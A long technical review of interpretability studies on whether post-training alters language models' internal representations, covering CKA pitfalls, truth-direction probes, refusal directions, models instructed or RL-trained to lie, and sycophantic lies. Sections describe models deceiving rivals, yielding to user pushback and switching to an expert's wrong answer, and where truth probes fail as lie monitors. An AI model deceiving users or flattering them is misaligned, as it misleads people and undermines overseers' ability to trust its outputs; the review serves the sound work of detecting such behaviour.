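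CCA seems to do better here, but because it weights all dimensions equally, it also counts those that contain only noise. To avoid this, a common variant described by Klabunde and colleagues first discards the smallest components, usually keeping just enough to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, the nine large dimensions explain 98.9%, so the honesty dimension is narrowly kept. It would be discarded if its variance were 0.9 instead of 1.

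Whether a high CKA is informative about honesty depends on how much of a real model's variance lies along the honesty dimension, which has to be measured. If that dimension had a variance of 10 like the others, deleting it would lower CKA to 0.95, which a careful researcher might notice.

CKA has the same weakness when applied to trained networks. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tested image networks designed to respond predictably to rotation, and destroyed information in their activations by interpolating and downsampling them. A direct measure of the damage ran from 0 to 0.236, while CKA never fell below 0.998. Shuffling the images lowered CKA to about 0.07, which shows that the score could fall. Interpolation had changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and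 colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance components could leave CKA high even when it made probes significantly less accurate.

### Low scores without a relevant change

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives a formula for how far irrelevant noise can lower CKA. If two networks share the same k dimensions, and one also has strong noise spread over many others, their CKA on P examples is at most about √(k/P). With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 examples, that limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy network contains everything in the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of networks compute exactly the same function while their CKA tends to 0.

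A handful of texts can have the same effect. Davari and colleagues prove that moving some of the points in a table far enough in any direction lowers CKA toward a limit that is usually small, even if only one point moves. In the ten-dimension example with 1,000 texts, moving one typical text further and further away would lower CKA toward about 0.003. The move has to be large, since shifting that text by 300 units along one irrelevant dimension, about 31 times the length of a typical activation, would lower CKA only to about 0.3.

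In their experiments, they took a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 training images and fitted linear boundaries that sorted about 91% of the images into the correct classes. They then moved the activations for some of the images in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations fell quickly to 0, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. A frozen probe would have correctly shown that the distinction between classes was intact.

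Davari and colleagues also retrained the classifier so that the CKA between its layers matched patterns they chose, while its outputs stayed close to the original. They drew a Christmas tree and a carrot in the layer-by-layer map of scores, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they made all the layers look alike, retraining moved the representations of a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest. They add that such shifts don't necessarily occur in most applications, and they don't intend to discredit CKA. But they advise particular caution with downloaded pretrained models, whose training the researcher neither knows nor controls. Most comparisons of released base and assistant models use models like these.

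### High scores without a relevant similarity

Two networks can get a high similarity score because they were given the same inputs. Two sentences about Paris share words, so almost any language model will give them similar activations in its early layers, whatever it has learned about truth. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem on the first layer of an image network. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. The two random networks had a CKA of 0.99 with each other, while the trained network and a fine-tuned copy had a CKA of only 0.95.

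Their correction works on the matrices of similarities between examples. For each network, they fit the matrix K as a multiple α of the similarities between the raw inputs, K⁰, and keep what is left over:

K − αK⁰

After similarity between the inputs is removed, CKA is 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair, which is the expected order. A larger test measured how well each score distinguished 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the random networks were generated, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely. So the correction helps most in early layers, where activations still resemble the input. For a language model, researchers would also have to decide what counts as similarity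 between inputs, such as shared words or similar token embeddings, and a poor choice could remove part of the property they want to study.

Too few texts also inflate the score. If two unrelated networks have activations made up of d independent numbers of equal variance, their expected CKA on n texts is roughly d / (n + d), rather than 0. With 4,096 numbers, that is 0.80 on 1,000 texts and still 0.09 on 40,960. Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer dimensions, which makes the inflation smaller but harder to calculate. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses a debiased version of CKA to correct for this, and Klabunde and colleagues also stress the need for one when there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation.

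Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one table so that each text is paired with the wrong partner, compute the score again, and repeat this 200 times. The score that only about 5% of these runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold))

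If the observed CKA is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47.

When researchers don't know which layers to compare, they can take the highest score from any pair. But two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the highest score will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore also take the highest score in each shuffled run, and compare the real maximum with those. They applied this calibration to the claim that vision and language models develop more similar representations as they become more capable. The correlation between CKA and a language model's capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Scores based on whether two models give each item the same nearest neighbours barely changed.

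The correction can distort a trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance level of the maximum rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so calibration can subtract more from some models' scores than from others'. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop without comparing any two models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the last layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign.

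Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a base model and its fine-tuned version, because a researcher can compare layer 12 with layer 12. The shuffled baseline is less useful for such a pair, since it tests whether two models have anything in common, and a fine-tuned model obviously has something in common with its base model. A better baseline is the control described earlier, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on unrelated material.

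### Emotions before and after post-training

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses distance matrices to compare six small base models with their assistant versions. Developers had post-trained the assistants with some mixture of SFT, DPO and RLHF, all of which Jeong calls RLHF. The study can't separate the effect of any one stage, or of training for helpfulness, from the rest.

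Jeong gave each model short passages describing someone feeling one of 21 emotions, counting "neutral". Jeong averaged the last-token activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all 21, and computed the cosine similarity for each of the 210 pairs. The score was the rank correlation between the base model's 210 values and the assistant's.

| Model family | Correlation between base model and assistant |
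|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.190 |

Jeong concludes that post-training left emotion geometry essentially unchanged in the first five families, and suggests that it reorganises only representations that are not yet well formed, as in Gemma. The Gemma result only weakly supports this suggestion. In the base model, activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. Its emotion matrix correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model's, but Jeong warns that such a matrix is unreliable, so the low correlation can't show what training did. The comparison also used layer 9 of the base model and layer 15 of the assistant, because Jeong chose the layer that best separated the emotions in each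 model.

The five high correlations are more reliable, but how small a change they represent depends on what they are compared with. Assistants from different families correlated at 0.83 on average, and most of the base models were clearly closer than that to their own assistants. Llama 3.2 is an exception. Its base and assistant versions correlated at 0.918, so by this measure post-training changed it about as much as the Llama 3.2 assistant differs from the Llama 3.1 assistant (0.919), which has a different size and training data.

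A correlation over 210 pairs can also stay high when one emotion's similarities change a lot, because each emotion appears in only 20 pairs. If fine-tuning replaced those 20 similarities with unrelated values of the same spread and left the other 190 unchanged, the expected correlation would be about 190/210, or 0.90. The scores for Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 are barely above 0.90, so they are consistent with either a small change in every emotion or a nearly complete reorganisation of one.

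Jeong's study also tested behaviour relevant to sycophancy, using ten scenarios in which a user pushed back five times against a correct answer. The Qwen 2.5 assistant gave up its answer in eight scenarios and the Llama 3.2 assistant in two, yet their emotion matrices correlated at 0.81. Jeong infers that the difference in yielding arises in later steps that use a shared emotion representation. That is possible, but the result would look the same if yielding depended on something other than emotion, such as how the model represents the user's confidence. Both models also read identical passages, so some of the 0.81 may come from the text, as in Cui's random networks. The comparison covers only one pair of models, with ten scenarios each.

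The choice of procedure can affect measured similarity far more than post-training does. Jeong also extracted emotion vectors from text that the models wrote themselves, using two sets of choices about prompts, sampling, layer and token position. With the same weights, the two resulting matrices correlated at 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. With those choices fixed, storing the weights at lower numerical precision gave correlations of 0.22 and 0.53. A researcher who took the base model's matrix from one paper and the assistant's from another could easily mistake a difference in method for an effect of training.

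### What would make "no change" informative

A high similarity score rules out a change in how a model represents honesty only if such a change would have lowered the score. Researchers can test this by removing the truth direction from a copy of the base model's activations and computing CKA between the original and the altered copy. If the result is 0.9994, as in the ten-dimension example, then a score of 0.999 between the base model and its assistant does not rule out the loss of the truth direction. If the removal lowers CKA to 0.8 and the assistant scores 0.99, the truth direction has probably not disappeared. It could still have rotated, because rotating the whole space does not change CKA.

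A second measure helps only if it weights the dimensions differently. If high-variance dimensions dominate both measures, a high score on the second adds little evidence to a high score on the first. Linear CKA and a rank-based RSA both compare the overall arrangement of the examples, but *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found only a moderate correlation between their results.

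It is more effective to reduce other sources of variation by computing the difference-in-means direction from statements that each have a true and a false version. The honesty dimension is then no longer outweighed by nine larger ones. Researchers should not centre the differences between the two versions, because centring would remove the part that all the pairs share. They can then compare the vector's length and direction before and after fine-tuning without any rotation.

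## Does the direction that separates true from false statements survive post-training?

A researcher can reuse a probe trained on a base model on the assistants made from it only if post-training leaves the truth direction largely in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and concluded that post-training generally preserves how a model represents truth.

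The study covers two families of models. One includes Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version, and an SFT version that other developers trained from the same base model on the Tülu 3 collection of example responses. The other includes Mistral-7B, its Instruct version, and an SFT version trained on the older Tülu 2 collection. The Instruct models went through their developers' full post-training, so the study can't isolate the effect of training for helpfulness. The SFT models are also not earlier stages of the Instruct models, so a difference between the two doesn't measure what preference optimisation added.

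### Three tests of one direction

Du and colleagues used sets of short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In each model, they calculated the difference-in-means direction at the last token, using layer 12 for Llama and layer 13 for Mistral. In the main text, they describe using a four-shot prompt for this step, with two true and two false labelled examples followed by the new statement and the words "This statement is:". In the appendix, however, they state that they gave the models bare statements at this step and used the four-shot prompt only for the steering test.

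The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity with one another. Du and colleagues then used each direction as a probe. They calculated the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so the probe could not succeed by learning the test topic. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for the Llama family.

| Test set | Base probe on base model | SFT model: own probe / base probe | Instruct model: own probe / base probe |
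|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 / 85.32 | 94.65 / 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.45 / 98.88 | 95.18 / 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 91.96 / 93.12 | 88.73 / 92.18 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.01 / 95.64 | 98.75 / 96.46 |
| Element symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 / 97.02 | 96.18 / 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 / 77.72 | 82.47 / 80.86 |

The frozen base probe was never more than 2.3 points worse than the post-trained model's own probe, and it was often better. It can do better because a difference in means isn't chosen to maximise accuracy, and because both probes are tested on an unfamiliar topic. For statements about cities, the base probe also did much better on the Instruct model than on the base model. Post-training seems to have made the truth of these statements easier to detect along the base model's direction. The Mistral Instruct model gave similar results.

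Finally, Du and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations to turn its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", or subtracted it to do the reverse. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of false statements. Their score is the share of the possible increase that steering achieved:

effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

If steering raised D from −0.8 to 0.82 for a false statement, the effect would be the increase of 1.62 divided by the largest possible increase of 1.8, or 0.9. For true statements, the score divides the decrease in D by the largest possible decrease. On cities, the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88 and the base direction had an effect of 0.90. Across all sets and both model families, the two effects differed by at most 0.04. The direction therefore still affects later layers when the model gives its verdict, in addition to separating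 true from false statements.

However, steering is not very sensitive to small rotations of the direction. Du and colleagues added the direction at five successive layers of the Llama models. Each layer builds on the one below, so the additions could add up to about five times the gap between true and false statements. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the model's own would still move activations about four times that gap along the model's own direction.

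The evidence on SFT alone comes from a single model. Du and colleagues left the Mistral SFT model out of the truth tests because it did no better than guessing on them, although it judged most kinds of statement well in their other experiments. Its failure may have an ordinary cause, but it may also be that the truth direction did not survive SFT in this model.

### Why refusal is a useful contrast

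High similarity would mean little if these methods found it for every property. Refusal is a good comparison because developers deliberately change it during post-training. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They removed it from the Instruct model's activations while the model processed harmful prompts, and added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table shows the share of Llama Instruct's responses that began with a refusal.

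| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct model | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| SFT model | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The Instruct model's own direction controlled refusal almost completely, while the base model's direction had almost no effect on it. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the other two directions. These results show that the tests can detect a difference between directions when there is one.

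These results don't show that post-training rotated an existing refusal direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing its own direction lowered that to just 17%, so it may have had no effective refusal direction to preserve. Du and colleagues also used different prompt templates for the base and Instruct models and took the Llama directions from different token positions, which could have lowered the cosine similarity.

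Results from other families are mixed. In Gemma-2-9B, where the token position was the same, removing the base direction lowered refusals only from 0.98 to 0.87, while removing the Instruct direction lowered them to 0. In the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction did (0.04).

### Moving activations from one model to another

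A direction captures only one aspect of an activation. To compare whole activations, Du and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They saved the activation at one layer and token while the model read the true statement, inserted it at the same layer and token while the model read the false one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE".

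In each model, the influential tokens were those for the city and the country, and the last token. Maps of this influence for Llama's base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. The maps are coarse because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of the range to zero. The result also held for statements from the Tülu training data, so it was not limited to facts absent from the fine-tuning data.

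They then patched activations between the two models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The new representations may not be about truth, since a patch carries everything in the activation, including information about the answer's format. But the asymmetry shows a limit of the probe test. A frozen base probe can confirm that the old direction still works, but it can't detect a second direction that post-training added.

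### How much rotation does a probe tolerate?

A probe trained before post-training can still work even if the model's truth direction has rotated. If the probe's scores for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the truth direction then rotates by an angle θ, and each class of activations is spread equally in all directions, the separation along the frozen probe falls from d to d cos θ. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993 when d = 4, and from 0.92 to 0.89 when d = 2.

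In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. The direction separating the two kinds of prompt had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.006 to +0.027. In a second set of models, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the direction rotated by 31 to 35 degrees. In these models, directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. A rotation of 30 degrees may therefore be a general effect of training rather than a change specific to the property being probed.

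The same experiments show that cosine similarity can be misleading. In one model family, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used, because a few numbers in each activation were large enough to dominate the calculation. Rescaling each number by its usual spread largely solved the problem. Without such a step, a high cosine may partly reflect a few large numbers that stayed the same. The agreement among all three of Du's tests is therefore stronger evidence than the cosine alone.

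Other work supports the idea that representations survive post-training. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes fitted to a base model's answers often predicted what the instruction-tuned version would say, even on questions it normally refused. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) probed individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, for whether an answer fitted the supplied text or image. The heads' scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between base language models and versions adapted to handle images, but at under 0.1 between unrelated families. These scores measure how well this information can be decoded from each head, so they don't show whether its direction stayed the same.

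The direction does not necessarily survive, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned existing assistants in several ways and measured the cosine similarity between truth probes from before and after. When they used SFT to make Llama 3.3 70B imitate a historical figure, the similarity was 0.97 at layer 30 and averaged 0.82 at layer 56. More intensive character training, which combined DPO with SFT, reduced it to 0.40 at layer 56. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which also makes models behave badly in unrelated areas, gave 0.58 in the same model, and 0.49 and 0.35 in two Qwen models.

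In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, false statements denying historical atrocities moved towards the region for true statements. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of these denials rose by 0.29 with a refit probe and 0.48 with a frozen one. Scores for false statements about neutral facts rose by only 0.01, so a test like Du's, which uses only neutral facts, would have missed the change. These results show that fine-tuning can alter the truth direction, but they don't show that ordinary post-training does, because none of these methods trains for helpfulness.

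### The layer and the prompt matter

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted on statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. A direction that tracked only whether the city is in the named country would behave this way. In the middle layers, the probe began to work on both kinds of statement.

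At layer 12, where Du and colleagues took their Llama directions, the model was still partway through this transition. A general truth direction and one that reverses for negated statements each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. All six sets in Du's probe test contain affirmative statements, which can't distinguish between these two directions. The direction that survived post-training may therefore partly represent whether the things a statement mentions belong together, rather than whether the statement is true.

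Probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes fitted on simple statements can still transfer to other topics and tests. One fitted on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities at layer 25. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes fitted on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than probes fitted on MMLU questions.

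The wording around a statement can matter even more. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles in early and middle layers, even though the model's weights were identical. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. The nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" also changed the direction, though less, so part of the effect came from merely adding text.

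Du and colleagues gave both models the same text in their truth tests, but assistants normally receive messages inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe on plain text in Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to statements inside such a template. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Layer 30 of this 80-layer model is proportionally as deep as layer 12 of a 32-layer model. Du's base probe might also fail inside a chat template, even though it works on plain statements.

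### Judging a statement is not lying

In Du's experiments, the right answer was always the truth, so the model had no reason to lie when it judged a statement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when models are told to lie, comparing instructions to assess statements honestly, neutrally or dishonestly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one.

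Long and colleagues fitted separate probes for each instruction (honest, neutral and dishonest) and could predict the answer the model was supposed to give under all three. They also split the activations into many sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under the dishonest instruction differed most from those under the honest one at around layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close together. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the factual signal and reverses its answer in later layers, but acknowledge that their probes can't prove this.

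The probe results fit other explanations too. Under the dishonest instruction, the intended answer is "False" whenever the statement is true. A newly fitted probe can predict the intended answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the sign, or by detecting the answer the model is about to give. Applying the probe fitted under the honest instruction to the dishonest condition, without refitting it, would be more informative, because only a probe that detects truth would still rank the statements correctly.

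Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran this kind of test in a simple game. The prompt stated a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model was supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are identical, so a probe fitted on those cases could be detecting either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC for the true value is a must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

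In a version of Gemma-2-9B that followed written instructions to deceive rivals, the probe fitted on allies had a final-layer AUROC for truth of 0.015 on rivals. A probe fitted on both groups scored 1.000. Models that had learned to deceive through reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. The true value was still readable, but the first probe had tracked something closer to the required answer. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. It may also have been reading a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the value outright.

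Du's truth direction has the same ambiguity, because every true statement called for the answer "TRUE". A direction that represents giving that answer, rather than truth, could transfer between models and steer their verdicts just as well. The choice of layer makes this explanation less likely, since the probes that inverted in Jayabahu's main comparisons had classified statements correctly at earlier layers. It is also less likely if Du and colleagues calculated the direction from bare statements alone, because the models had not yet been asked for a verdict.

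A direction that tracks truth in this setting may not cover every kind of lie. Being explicitly ordered to deceive differs from having a user mildly insist on a mistake, and post-training appears to move the model's representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. A probe trained on the base model could therefore still work on statements about cities but miss the lies that training for helpfulness is most likely to encourage.

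## Does post-training separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models represent sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods before and after post-training. In Llama base models, a probe fitted on plain facts could detect some sycophantic lies, but in the chat versions it did only a little better than guessing. The paper concludes that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and suggests that this may explain why chat models are so sycophantic. The first claim has reasonable support in Llama models and weaker support in Qwen models, while the second has very little support. The chat versions went through their developers' full post-training, so neither claim is specifically about training for helpfulness.

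### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five kinds.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
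| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the others, about 1,200 of each kind, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. They then presented each statement to the model under study as an assistant's reply and averaged the model's activations over the reply's tokens.

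The models produced the sycophantic lies themselves. Ying and colleagues first asked a model a multiple-choice question about science, mathematics or medicine with nothing else in the prompt, and took its answer as its belief. They then asked the question again after a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that as a sycophantic lie. The honest example in each pair had the same question and biography, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

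In a second set, Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies and called this expectation-inverted lying.

The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was fitted on, and probes fitted on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But these probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. Labelling partly explains this failure, because any probe that picked up literal truth in the inverted set would learn it backwards. Reversed labels can't explain the result for sycophantic lies, where the scores were close to chance.

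A probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best single-domain probe. One direction can therefore be used to decode both sycophantic lies and factual falsehoods, but their representations need not have anything in common. Suppose factual statements produce (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while answers to a user produce (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe that uses only the first number separates true statements from false ones but gives every answer to the user the same score. A probe that adds the two numbers separates both sets by combining two unrelated distinctions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be such combinations.

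Lie detectors also often transfer poorly to kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes fine-tuning open models to report whether they had just lied, using lies from 12 settings. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie used in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Sycophantic lies may be further from ordinary falsehoods than most lies are, but it would not be unusual for a detector to miss them if they were unfamiliar.

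### Comparing probes by how their scores agree

Ying and colleagues wanted to know why some probes transfer and others don't. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide because it treats every dimension of the activation equally. An activation in Llama 70B has 8,192 numbers, but these data effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in all the remaining dimensions and still give almost every text the same score. The researchers therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

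cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. If a is (1, 1) and b is (1, −1), their ordinary cosine is 0. Suppose the first number in each activation has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The top of the fraction is then 100 − 1 = 99 and the bottom is √101 × √101 = 101, so the weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98.

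The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe adds the two numbers and the other subtracts the second from the first, but the first varies ten times as much as the second, so the scores rise and fall almost together. Probe weights multiply activations, so a difference between two probes matters more where the activations vary more. The Mahalanobis distance used in neuroscience contains Σ⁻¹ instead because it compares activations, not probes.

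Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe fitted on one dataset would work on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine. R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit accounts for. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test in other layers and models and on tasks unrelated to truth. The measure's R² was at least 0.93 every time, while that of ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

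They also worked out why the relation is so nearly straight. For normally distributed scores, the transferred probe's AUROC is again Φ(d/√2), where the two classes' average scores are d standard deviations apart. If the classes are also equal in size, and the best possible probe separates them very widely, the similarity between the transferred probe and that best probe is

cos_Σ = d / √(4 + d²)

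Both expressions rise steeply near d = 0 and level off similarly, so one is almost a linear function of the other. The fit is looser for difference-in-means probes (R² = 0.79). Their scores also vary with things other than the property of interest, which affects the correlation.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity and AUROC are so closely tied that a fall in the similarity after post-training adds little information beyond a fall in AUROC. Computing the similarity also requires labelled examples from the test domain, and a researcher who has those can measure AUROC directly.

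### The change between base and chat models

To compare models before and after post-training, Ying and colleagues fitted probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B one. By the formulas above, similarity fell from about 0.41 in both base models to 0.21 in the larger chat model and 0.16 in the smaller one. A 3B Llama model showed the same pattern, as did probes fitted on sycophantic lies and tested on facts. Even the base models' AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a reliable monitor.

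In the 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models, the result depended on how strongly the logistic regression used to fit the probes penalized large weights. With the weak penalty that Ying and colleagues had chosen for their main experiments, the Qwen models showed no loss of alignment after post-training. The loss appeared only when they made the penalty 10,000 times stronger, a setting they also used for the detailed results behind the Llama comparison. The stronger penalty may be preferable because it moves the probe towards the difference in means and keeps it from relying on many small features peculiar to one dataset. Relying on those features could hide a similarity in the base model.

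The paper and its appendices also don't specify whose answers the base models were given. If they were given the chat models' answers, a "lie" is an answer that contradicts the chat model's belief, which the base model may not have shared. The probe could then have been detecting wrong answers rather than lies by the base model. If each base model produced its own lies, the base and chat models probably switched answers on different questions, and one set of lies may have been harder to detect than the other.

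The paper also doesn't specify whether the base models read these answers inside a chat template. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a template could reduce a truth probe's performance to chance in some layers, so a difference in format might cause part of the drop. A cleaner comparison would give both models the same conversations in the same format, and keep only the questions that both answered the same way when no user had expressed a view.

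### How the factual truth direction can survive

Du and colleagues found that post-training largely preserved the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Ying and colleagues also tested. The findings are compatible because Du compared the factual direction before and after post-training, while Ying compared the factual direction with the sycophantic one inside each model. Both results follow if the factual direction stays where it is and the sycophantic direction turns away from it. A turn of about 15 degrees would be enough, because a similarity of 0.41 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees and 0.16 to about 81.

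That is the simplest way to combine the two studies, but we can't tell from Ying's results alone which direction moved, or whether either did. In the example with probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), suppose fine-tuning raised the variance of the second number from 1 to 100. The weighted cosine would fall from 0.98 to 0 even though neither probe had changed. Factual probes would then miss sycophantic lies because the lies and honest answers varied more in other ways.

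A general drift of directions during training could also contribute. If post-training independently rotated the factual and sycophantic directions by 30 degrees each, a similarity of 0.41 would shrink to 0.41 × cos² 30°, or about 0.31. The AUROC would then fall from 0.74 to about 0.68 without any change specific to sycophancy. Tsatsos measured rotations of about this size, although with ordinary angles. But the probes for different kinds of truth still transferred well to one another in the chat model, which would be unlikely if those directions had drifted much independently.

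Frozen probes could help settle this. Researchers would fit one probe for facts and another for sycophantic lies on the base model, then apply both unchanged to the chat model. If only the fact probe still worked, the sycophantic direction would have moved. If both still worked, any separation would more likely come from a change in the surrounding variation.

### Does the separation explain sycophancy?

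The proposed explanation assumes that post-training makes models more sycophantic when a user states an answer alongside the question, which is the kind of sycophancy the dataset measures. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 13 models from five families, including the base models. It measured how much a claim that a wrong answer was correct reduced the model's preference for the right one, rather than how often the model changed its answer. These measures can give different results. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 1 unit of log-odds and a claim reduces that by 1.5, so the answer changes. If the chat model favours the right answer by 4 units and the same claim reduces that by 2.5, its answer stays the same even though the claim had more influence.

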